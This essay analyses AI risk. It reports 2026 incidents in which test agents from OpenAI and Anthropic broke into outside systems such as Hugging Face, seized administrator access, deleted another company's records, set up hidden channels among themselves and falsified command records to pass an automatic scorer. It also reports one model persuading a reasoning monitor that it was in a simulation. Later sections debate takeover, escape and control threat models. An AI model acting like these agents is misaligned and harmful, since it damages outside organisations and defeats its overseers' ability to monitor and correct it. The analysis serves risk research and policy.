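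The correction matters because the July diagnosis pointed mainly to better network settings and monitoring of tests. Those would have prevented these intrusions but not changed how the model behaves when it can reach a real target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident with Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing.

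### The lags compared

The dates give the following lags, counted from the start of the activity until the developer stopped it or halted the tests in which it occurred:

| Round | Began | Developer detected it | Developer stopped it | Start to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages among OpenAI's agents | May 12 | Late May | July 20 | 10 weeks |
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | 9 days |
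| Anthropic's earliest April intrusion | April | July 24 | July 23 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | January | August | July 23 | About 6 months |

Anthropic halted the tests a day before it identified the April intrusion and weeks before it learned of the January one. The attacks were long over by then, because each run involved only 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay was in detecting the intrusions, whereas OpenAI had most of the necessary facts by late June and was slow to decide.

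Safeguards can fail unnoticed for even longer. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons.

These lags are short next to the years that cum-ex and the bank conduits lasted, but recoverability depends on how much damage a system can do in the time available, and the agents worked quickly. Nine days is about 16 times as long as they needed to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control in several parts of the company's network. OpenAI responded far too slowly to limit the damage. Hugging Face's defenses helped limit it, and so, to a large extent, did the agents' narrow aims. Many of the agents also stopped on July 12 when their test runs ended.

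### Repairs and lasting losses

OpenAI's responders deleted the administrator accounts that agents had created, closed their message channels and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By July 23 the company had stopped work on the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later it found and shut down one more version. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

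When OpenAI's monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on call must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Of OpenAI's changes, this one best addresses the June failure, because the default on June 27 was to let the test continue. OpenAI also requires monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

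Anthropic added monitors that can block dangerous actions as they happen, and set security requirements for its testing partners. In trials on the three main incidents, these live monitors reliably caught the behavior. Another new type of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. The models are only partly repaired. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behavior outside the simulation.

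Some of the damage can't be reversed. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't retrieve every copy of private data that was briefly public. Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. The 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package had already run it when the registry took it down. These losses may never be fully compensated, but they were still recoverable because the organizations could investigate, repair their systems and change their practices.

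Researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The events of early July support this view, since OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and agents found another within about a day of the restart.

### The inquiries in the European Union

Public authorities have moved more slowly than the companies. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It already knew about the incidents. An official quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly.

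By mid-October the Commission had sent both companies formal requests for information about how they secure, test and monitor their models. On November 6 it sent a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on November 24. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though it might wait until January. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the replies.

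Any formal investigation will therefore start about five months after the breach, and a fine or an order would come later still. This is quick by the standards of financial regulation. Unlike a company's emergency response, a regulator's investigation examines whether the company met its duties and can force changes that the company would not make on its own. The Commission could not have stopped the agents in July even with its full powers.

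The Commission also depends on the companies to find out what happened. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A reporting deadline is of little use for an intrusion like the one in January, which Anthropic took about seven months to discover.

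It is also unclear whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and all the intrusions happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not cover the test itself, but argues that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

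The case for applying the Act looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, than for the research model, which did most of the damage but which OpenAI never meant to sell. If the lawyers who favor the exemption are right, the Commission would have the least authority over models that companies test without their usual safeguards. The Commission could fine a developer found in breach up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

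### Why the losses were recoverable

In all of these rounds, the overseers kept their ability to detect problems, decide what to do and change course. They came closest to losing some of it on July 19, when agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Even then, the company's alarms worked, its staff could remove the agents' accounts, and the agents did not control Hugging Face or the authorities.

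The five rounds, consisting of the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four intrusions, are too few to prove much on their own. Even if each had carried a 45 percent chance of a terminal loss, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in five rounds (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The risk may have been much lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from knowledge of the agents rather than the number of rounds.

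METR gave such a reason in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess was that "low" was correct as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

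METR's judgment supports the optimistic reading for the models of mid-2026, but is only weak evidence for later ones. Developers' methods might continue to work as models improve if losses were recoverable because those methods reliably detected and corrected misconduct. But if losses were recoverable mainly because the models could not do anything worse, that protection weakens with every gain in capability. Today's rounds would then be like the small losses at the start of a fast-growing series, from which we can tell little about how long the reserve will last.

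The agents' attempts to falsify records show one way detection could become harder. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had in places made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the cases the investigators saw were small. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scoring program, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people. The agents also described their deceptions openly in their written reasoning, which made the investigation much easier. More capable agents trying to mislead human investigators might not leave such a record.

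Repair could become harder too. OpenAI ended the July attack for good by shutting down the research model and locking away its weights, which it could do because the model had never left the company. OpenAI expects many other models to be about as capable soon, including ones that anyone can download, which no developer can recall once other people have copies.

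## Whether an AI failure could be unrecoverable

The AI incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The objection to the optimistic reading is about more capable systems, and it holds only if there is a realistic chance that one of their failures would be terminal for humanity. Several writers doubt that anyone has shown there is such a chance.

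### What makes a try critical

In his analysis of the phrase "first critical try", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an action that relies on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if a critical failure would follow were the assumption false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water makes a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water is not poisoned. The drinker could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because poisoned bottles are so rare. Similarly, a small experiment next to a supervolcano is a critical try for humanity, since it could conceivably set off an eruption that kills everyone, but it may still be sensible. The phrase means that a failure would be final, even if failure is extremely unlikely.

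The phrase also doesn't imply that success takes great skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is secretly waiting for an opportunity to seize power. That figure may only reflect ignorance about what this kind of training produces. If it never produces such models, the release is safe however careless the developer is, although taking the chance was still reckless. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, by practicing in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough. Whether AI developers can practice this way is a separate question from whether a failure would be final.

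Carlsmith says the first critical try comes when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. Until then, people are safe from a takeover whatever the systems want, but afterwards their safety depends on what the systems choose to do. The boundary may not be sharp, because any attempt would succeed only with some probability, which might rise slightly with each new model. People may not know when they have reached this point, and getting through it once is not enough, because every later system with the same advantage is another critical try. Even a developer who relies on a model being too weak to take over is making a critical try, because the tests that measured its weakness have to be right.

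### One AI system or many

In the simplest of Carlsmith's four cases, a single AI system could take over without help. He counts copies of a model as one system if they work toward the same goals, so the system might run in many data centers. The loss would be terminal if it tried to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should aim to prevent any system from being in this position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. That would mean spreading advanced AI among many owners and continually improving defenses. Preventing this would be much harder if one system could copy or improve itself faster than its rivals, or started far ahead of them.

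Using other AI systems to restrain a powerful one is an obvious defense that can create the conditions for a coordinated takeover. A company may need AI to protect its network from an AI hacker, and more AI to check work that its staff can't understand. A state may want an automated army because its rivals have one. If these systems can coordinate and would win by acting together, humanity depends on them to choose not to. Carlsmith expects some set of AI systems to reach this position eventually if development continues unabated.

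People could delay that by relying less on AI agents for protection and more on ordinary software that engineers can verify, AI tools that do not act on their own, and technologies that favor the defender. They could also try to stop the agents from communicating, though OpenAI's experience in 2026 is discouraging. It had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared channel.

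A coordinated takeover also needs enough participants. In a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that billions of capable AI agents may exist before the first superintelligence, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. How much this helps depends on how many agents a takeover requires. If it required nearly all of them, a few loyal ones could stop it by raising the alarm, but if a tenth were enough, it could succeed even though most were loyal.

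AI systems might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a short period. They could even be fighting one another. A shared cause is easier to imagine than many systems happening to act at the same moment for unrelated reasons. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power attractive to many systems at once. One system's visible attempt could prompt others to join in, or to act before people tightened security.

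Paul Christiano describes a version in which a few automated systems malfunction in response to some shock. This makes conditions stranger for the rest, so more of them fail, and frightened people make matters worse. The loss would be unrecoverable if the failures spread faster than people could repair them and left nobody able to restart essential services. Carlsmith considers this case even harder to avoid than a coordinated takeover, because cutting communication between the agents does not prevent it. Using unrelated models for different services and keeping some services able to run without AI should reduce the danger.

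If the uncoordinated failures are spread over a long period, people have more time to correct each one. Suppose an AI system escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated system does the same in another. If people have already shut down the first, they face only one escaped system. When escapes occur at a steady rate of *a* per year and each takes T years to contain, the average number of systems at large is *a* × T. If each takes half a year to contain, two escapes a year give an average of one system at large, and twenty a year give an average of ten. Society could put up with this indefinitely if it could withstand that many systems at once. The loss would become unrecoverable only if containment kept falling behind, either because escapes became more frequent or because the systems at large obstructed further containment.

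### Losing control without a takeover

In Carlsmith's cases, AI systems seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI system tried to take it. On their account, institutions serve people both because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and roughly 60 percent of output pays for labor. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even the cruelest regimes of the past depended on people in this way, which limited what those regimes could do and how long they could last.

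AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people by doing the same work better or more cheaply. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not, and governments would fear falling behind other governments. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states that rely on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they do not need citizens' taxes.

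Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In the absolute form, people struggle to obtain basic necessities because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The early signs could be misleading. In a simple model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people who cannot afford to live. It stresses that no single agent or event causes the loss, so there may be no obvious moment to intervene.

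Remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy things again, but they depend for that income on a government that no longer needs them. If the government regulates AI-generated media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what voters read and hear.

Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of the tipping points to future research, but the definition of a terminal loss suggests where to look. Mass unemployment is recoverable while elections still decide who governs, because voters can demand redistribution or limits on AI. Even the loss of free elections can be recoverable, as long as a government needs workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse to fire. People would lose the last of these means of correction when a government could raise revenue, run its services and suppress a revolt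 without their help. Automating the police and the army is therefore probably more dangerous than automating offices, even if it affects far fewer jobs.

Before that step, people might be able to change course but unwilling to accept what they would lose by doing so. American bank regulators were in this position in 2004 and corrected their mistake six years later. Such unwillingness is more dangerous if people are also losing the ability to act.

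*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow route to unrecoverable failure, caused by damage more than dependence. It contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event brings about an irreversible collapse. In its example, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents after years of AI-driven manipulation, cybercrime, surveillance and unemployment. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news cannot organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

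Society may recover from many shocks, but each recovery is incomplete. Suppose society starts with a reserve of 100 units, each shock does 10 units of damage, and repairs restore only 8. After 36 shocks, the record shows 36 recoveries in a row, but the reserve is down to 28. A shock of 30 units, which society could easily have absorbed at the start, would now be terminal.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent. Survivors might still rebuild, and Bostrom, in his work on existential risk, asks anyone who proposes a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would fail. Kulveit and colleagues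 answer this better, because in their account the institutions that block correction keep working.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in both accounts only make matters worse, while real societies also resist, fight and reverse course. People react to what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down. If people expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom, they may organize against it long before it can. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

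The criticism gives reason to think that a smooth loss of human power is less likely. However, Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and argue that competition and the growing influence of AI companies would weaken it. The outcome depends on whether people resist while governments and companies still need them. Jedlička also does not claim that the resistance would be peaceful, and a violent conflict over AI could itself be the kind of shock that sets off many failures at once.

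### Steps that nobody can undo

An irreversible step does not necessarily lead to an unrecoverable failure. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could lock away its research model because the weights had never left the company. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, explains that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to bypass its safeguards. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, adds that misuse of these models is also harder to prevent and trace.

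The developer has then lost some ability to detect misuse and one means of repair, but society has other means. Companies can fix the software flaws that a model exploits, governments can strengthen critical infrastructure, and lawmakers can restrict later releases. Published models can also help the people making repairs, as one did when Hugging Face investigated the attack.

Publishing a model would be terminal only if the model could cause a terminal loss, on its own or when someone used it, and defenders could not prepare in time. For a sufficiently capable model, the upload might be the first critical try, because the developer could do nothing afterwards to change the outcome. One developer could also make this decision for everyone it affected, even if every other developer chose not to publish.

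Some steps are reversible at first but can still end in a terminal loss. A government that gives an AI system control of its weapons can take back that control only until the system is able to refuse.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The best-known case for expecting an unrecoverable AI failure is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that present training methods would give a superintelligence strange goals, and that it would kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs.

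Barnett and colleagues argue that a credible theory of hostile superintelligence should also make testable predictions about weaker systems, though they do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI models every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be poisoned, but it is unreasonable to suspect so without specific evidence. They add that the misconduct Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien.

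One reply is that current models have no reason to attempt a takeover. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no known model could seize power or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying humanity. S.K. also doubts that human-like motives would be very reassuring, since many Germans came to support the Nazis. A reader commenting on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum similarly argues that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous.

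S.K.'s point about incentives is sound, but if good behavior by weak models is not evidence of safety, it becomes harder to say what observation would count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues were making this complaint.

Anyone who is sure that no AI failure will ever be terminal faces the same difficulty. Both sides expect today's models to leave humanity in control, so the dispute cannot be settled by observing that they do. A prediction that nobody can test in advance may be true, but nobody is entitled to much confidence in it. The lack of tests therefore most weakens claims of near certainty, such as Yudkowsky's remark, reported by Kraus, that the journalist Kevin Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. It weakens the claim that a terminal failure is possible much less, and the objection to the optimistic reading requires only that claim.

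Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be a sharp line between AI systems too weak to resist control and systems that could destroy humanity. They place Microsoft in between, because nobody could easily shut it down, but it could not easily take over the world. AI systems will pass through similar intermediate stages, during which people can observe problems and fix them. This is how developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

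This is a good argument that people will have opportunities to learn, but gradual progress does not remove the first critical try. If the chance that a takeover would succeed rises from almost nothing to 1 percent, then 10 percent, then 50 percent, there is no sharp line, and people still end up relying on the systems' motives. The intermediate stages help only if what people learn at each one still holds at the next.

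Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible dangers are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later fits this expectation quite well, because the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no evident intent to harm humanity. But it also shows that gaming a test can lead to a serious attack on an outside company. The disagreement is then more about how much damage ordinary gaming could do when the systems are far more capable than about whether AI motives are alien.

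### Three unsettled questions

Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Kraus notes that the book's argument about alignment relies heavily on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors, computer security and evolution. Such comparisons can mislead. Evolution, for example, had no engineers who could stop the process, test the results and make changes. Developers might also use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an intermediate system that is capable enough to help and safe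 enough to use.

A superhuman AI would not necessarily have the power to take over, since it might still need slow physical experiments to develop new weapons. Tighter security could stop it from stealing its own weights, and fast, cheap language models could monitor it for signs of malice. Evidence from 2026 on such monitoring is mixed. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried caught the behavior in all of the company's main incidents, but another type missed one.

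The third question is how society will react. In the book's story, the developer of an AI called Sable does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects an AI when the attacks begin. Kraus called these assumptions implausible in December 2025. By November 2026, society was more alert than in the story. The European Commission had powers over AI developers, the developers were testing their models, and Hugging Face had caught AI agents breaking into its systems. Even so, OpenAI had let its test continue after the warning in June, and the first repairs did not hold.

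The answers to these questions are linked, which affects the overall risk. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, a powerful system has an 80 percent chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system has an 80 percent chance of taking over, because the AI systems guarding against it are unreliable too. If alignment is easy, both chances are 10 percent. The overall chance of a takeover is then

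0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.325.

Someone who averaged each chance separately would get 45 percent for misalignment and 45 percent for success, and multiplying these gives only about 20 percent. The inputs are invented, but multiplying separate estimates for a series of obstacles makes people look too safe whenever the same mistake could remove several obstacles at once.

Kraus concludes that "uncertainty cuts both ways". Doubts about each step are a reason not to predict extinction with confidence, but even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

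### Evidence that would change the estimate

Another year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence if AI systems still lacked the power to cause one. Learning whether an AI system could keep itself running without human help would be more informative. A system that escapes onto rented computers still depends on people to supply electricity, replace hardware and make chips. The probability of a terminal loss should rise if AI systems become able to do these things themselves, and fall if they keep depending on human workers who could stop them. Evidence that defenders are finding and closing weaknesses faster than AI attackers can use them would also lower it.

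Evidence about motives is harder to obtain. The most useful tests would give a model what looks like a real opportunity to gain power without being caught. Repeated refusals would be reassuring if the model did not realize it was being tested. If models behaved well when a takeover looked hopeless but badly when it looked feasible, their good record so far would be very weak evidence of good motives. Mythos 5 kept attacking after hints that its targets were real, which suggests recklessness more than a wish for power. Its conduct therefore makes many uncoordinated failures more probable, and raises the probability of a planned takeover less. Signs that models from different developers were secretly cooperating would make a planned takeover more probable.

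For the slow routes, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also propose measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

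High figures on these measures would show how much people use AI, but not whether they could stop. A bank or ministry could test this more directly by taking a task back from its AI systems for a week. If it could do so at a tolerable cost, its dependence would still be reversible. If such trials became more expensive every year, or if officials no longer dared to hold them, that would be a warning even in a prosperous country where nothing had yet gone wrong.

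## Whether earlier AI failures would teach enough

Even if some AI failure would be terminal, people might first learn from smaller failures how to prevent it. Learning can keep the total risk low over many rounds, but only if the lessons of harmless failures also apply to terminal ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they will, while Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks they can. Experiments and incidents from 2026 give each side some support.

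### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before any AI system could kill everyone and a time after. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that developers have to align AI in the first period, when they can survive a failed test, and that the alignment then has to hold in the second. An AI system in the first period correctly sees no realistic way to take over, but a system in the second sees one.

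They compare this to choosing a dictator. Suppose someone is considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country, and first makes him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job, and Bob has no army with which to intimidate parliament and control the next election. If he behaves well in the town, he may be honest, or he may be waiting until he has real power to abuse.

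Developers could try to make the test more realistic by convincing a weaker AI that it could take over and training it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this trains an AI that was dumb enough to be fooled. An AI that has been told about a weapon also differs from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Developers could instead study a model's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test that theory in advance.

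A good theory can fail in this way after passing many tests. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything that physicists could measure, but it would have misdirected a spacecraft traveling close to the speed of light. The warnings were small, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand a system well, but they think AI researchers are nowhere near understanding AI that well.

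The dictator example shows that good behavior under supervision is weak evidence of good motives. It gives no reason to think Bob's motives are bad. Yudkowsky and Soares base that claim on their separate argument that present training methods produce strange goals.

### The Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, looks at how well preparation has worked in fields with much better theories than AI has. Before NASA launched Mars Observer, it had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky grants that the preparation helped, since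 a less experienced team would have failed much sooner, but it was not enough to get the probe into orbit.

Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. The line applied the lessons of the First World War, and he thinks it would easily have held in that war. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it too quickly for the French to respond, and France fell. The commanders' confidence came from their experience of the earlier war, but warfare had changed since then.

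Yudkowsky then imagines a French official who denies that France has only one try at the war, arguing that French and German soldiers will clash many times and the army can learn from each clash. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, because a project made up of small, repeatable tries may still be impossible to repeat as a whole. The gradual pace of events does not solve this problem. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not have rebuilt its defenses between the first and the second.

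This is right, and it follows from the definition of enforcement lag, because people can use a lesson only if they can carry out the repair before the next failure. But the examples do not show how often preparation falls short. Many space probes reached their targets, and many nuclear reactors have run safely. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write about the accidents and leave out the successes. The fall of France was also not a terminal loss. French governments could correct their mistakes again after 1944 because allies that Germany had not defeated helped to liberate the country, but humanity would have no such allies after losing control to AI.

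The essay's most direct argument about AI is that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, even if they are no cleverer when the billion arrives, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Yudkowsky thinks the change from testing weak AI to living with superintelligence is far larger than the change from testing a probe in a vacuum chamber to sending it into space, and that researchers understand AI systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

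### Barak's reply

Barak's main objection to the book, in his 2025 response, is that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line across what has so far been a continuous process. AI capabilities have grown exponentially but without sudden jumps, and different skills reach human level at different times. He therefore expects no single moment when AI becomes superhuman.

People also hand over responsibility in steps. Barak changes the dictator example so that there are many Bobs, each more capable than the last. The early ones work as interns, then as junior employees. Later ones do senior work and manage teams of other Bobs. Eventually a Bob might become mayor of a town, then run a province, and only then a country. For the last Bob's treachery to come as a surprise, all the earlier ones must have seemed perfectly helpful. They must have hidden their intentions without a single slip while still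 making mistakes in everything else.

Barak finds this very unlikely. If models tend to pursue their own goals covertly, he expects this to cause increasingly large harms long before any model could take over the world. An AI system that already controlled a medium-sized company could use the company for its own ends. In the account Barak attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, it would instead keep pretending to be loyal so that a later model could seize much more. Barak doubts that a model would identify so strongly with its successors.

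He adds that there will be many copies of each model, from several companies, and that overseers are likely to catch some of them misbehaving. If overseers had a 1 percent chance of catching each of 1,000 misbehaving copies, and the chances were independent, they would miss all of them about once in 23,000 times (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). But copies of one model are not independent. If one copy concludes that misbehaving now would be unwise, the others will probably conclude the same, so overseers will have no misbehavior to catch.

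Barak accepts much of the argument that AI is dangerous. He thinks that if AI systems were deeply integrated into the economy and all turned malicious at once, they could do unlimited damage, possibly including human extinction. He expects today's alignment methods to fail with more capable models unless researchers develop better ones. He also accepts that people might explain away each of a series of growing failures. In that case, he says, humanity would have missed many chances rather than having had only one.

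Yudkowsky could agree with that description, since France also missed several chances before 1940, including war games that suggested an attack through the Ardennes might work. The disagreement matters because Barak wants developers to keep releasing models in small steps and learning from them, while Yudkowsky and Soares want them to stop.

The speed of the steps matters too. Barak thinks the only plausible route to an abrupt change is AI that trains its own successors, and that even this would take months. In his example, one model takes eight months to train, the next four and the one after that two. This is slower than an overnight takeover, but it may be too fast for an overseer who needs three months to detect a failure, decide what to do and repair it. The overseer could correct a fault in the first model before the second was ready, but the third would arrive before the overseer had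 corrected the second.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI learned step by step from failures. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a worse failure that it had missed while learning from the others.

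### Would a model behave the same way?

Both sides think people can learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about whether a model that behaves well when it cannot take over would still behave well when it could. Another participant in the debate compared this change in circumstances to shipping a machine from America to Australia, where it usually still works. On this view, a new environment is dangerous only if it differs in a way that affects the machine.

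Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a real chance to take over is such a difference, because it removes the reason to cooperate. Some critics of Barak extend this argument to the smaller harms he expects to see first. A model clever enough to cause a moderate disaster might predict that people would respond by shutting it down or supervising it more closely. It would then do nothing, and people would get no warning. Barak answers that such self-control would develop gradually, so overseers would see clumsy attempts from models that had not yet acquired it.

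One critic imagined a model whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it estimates its chance at 23 percent. For 22 days its overseers see perfect behavior. If they make the model overestimate its chance by five points, it tries on day 18. They then learn that it is dangerous, but only by running an 18 percent risk of a terminal loss, and they still have to work out how to change it.

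A simple formula shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let *e* be the chance of a takeover attempt that tests suggest, and let *s* be the probability that the model behaves the same way once a takeover is possible. If its behavior changes, let *d* be the chance that it makes an attempt. The overall chance is

*s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *d*.

Suppose that tests suggest a chance *e* of only 0.1 percent, that *d* is 50 percent, and that *s* is 90 percent. The overall chance is then about 5.1 percent. Better test results that lowered *e* to 0.01 percent would reduce it only to about 5.0 percent, while raising *s* to 99 percent would reduce it to about 0.6 percent. These inputs are invented, but once a model does well in tests, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the tests do not carry over.

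A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that the dispute is about how much carries over, and that the essay offers no way to measure this. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Barak's side. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that *s* is below 100 percent, and Barak argues well that researchers can learn something about it as models gain power in steps, but neither gives a reason to choose an estimate of 90 percent over one of 99 percent.

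### When nobody can see the problem

People can learn from small, harmless failures only if they notice them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) observes that engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. He argues that if this method works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers should study cases where it fails.

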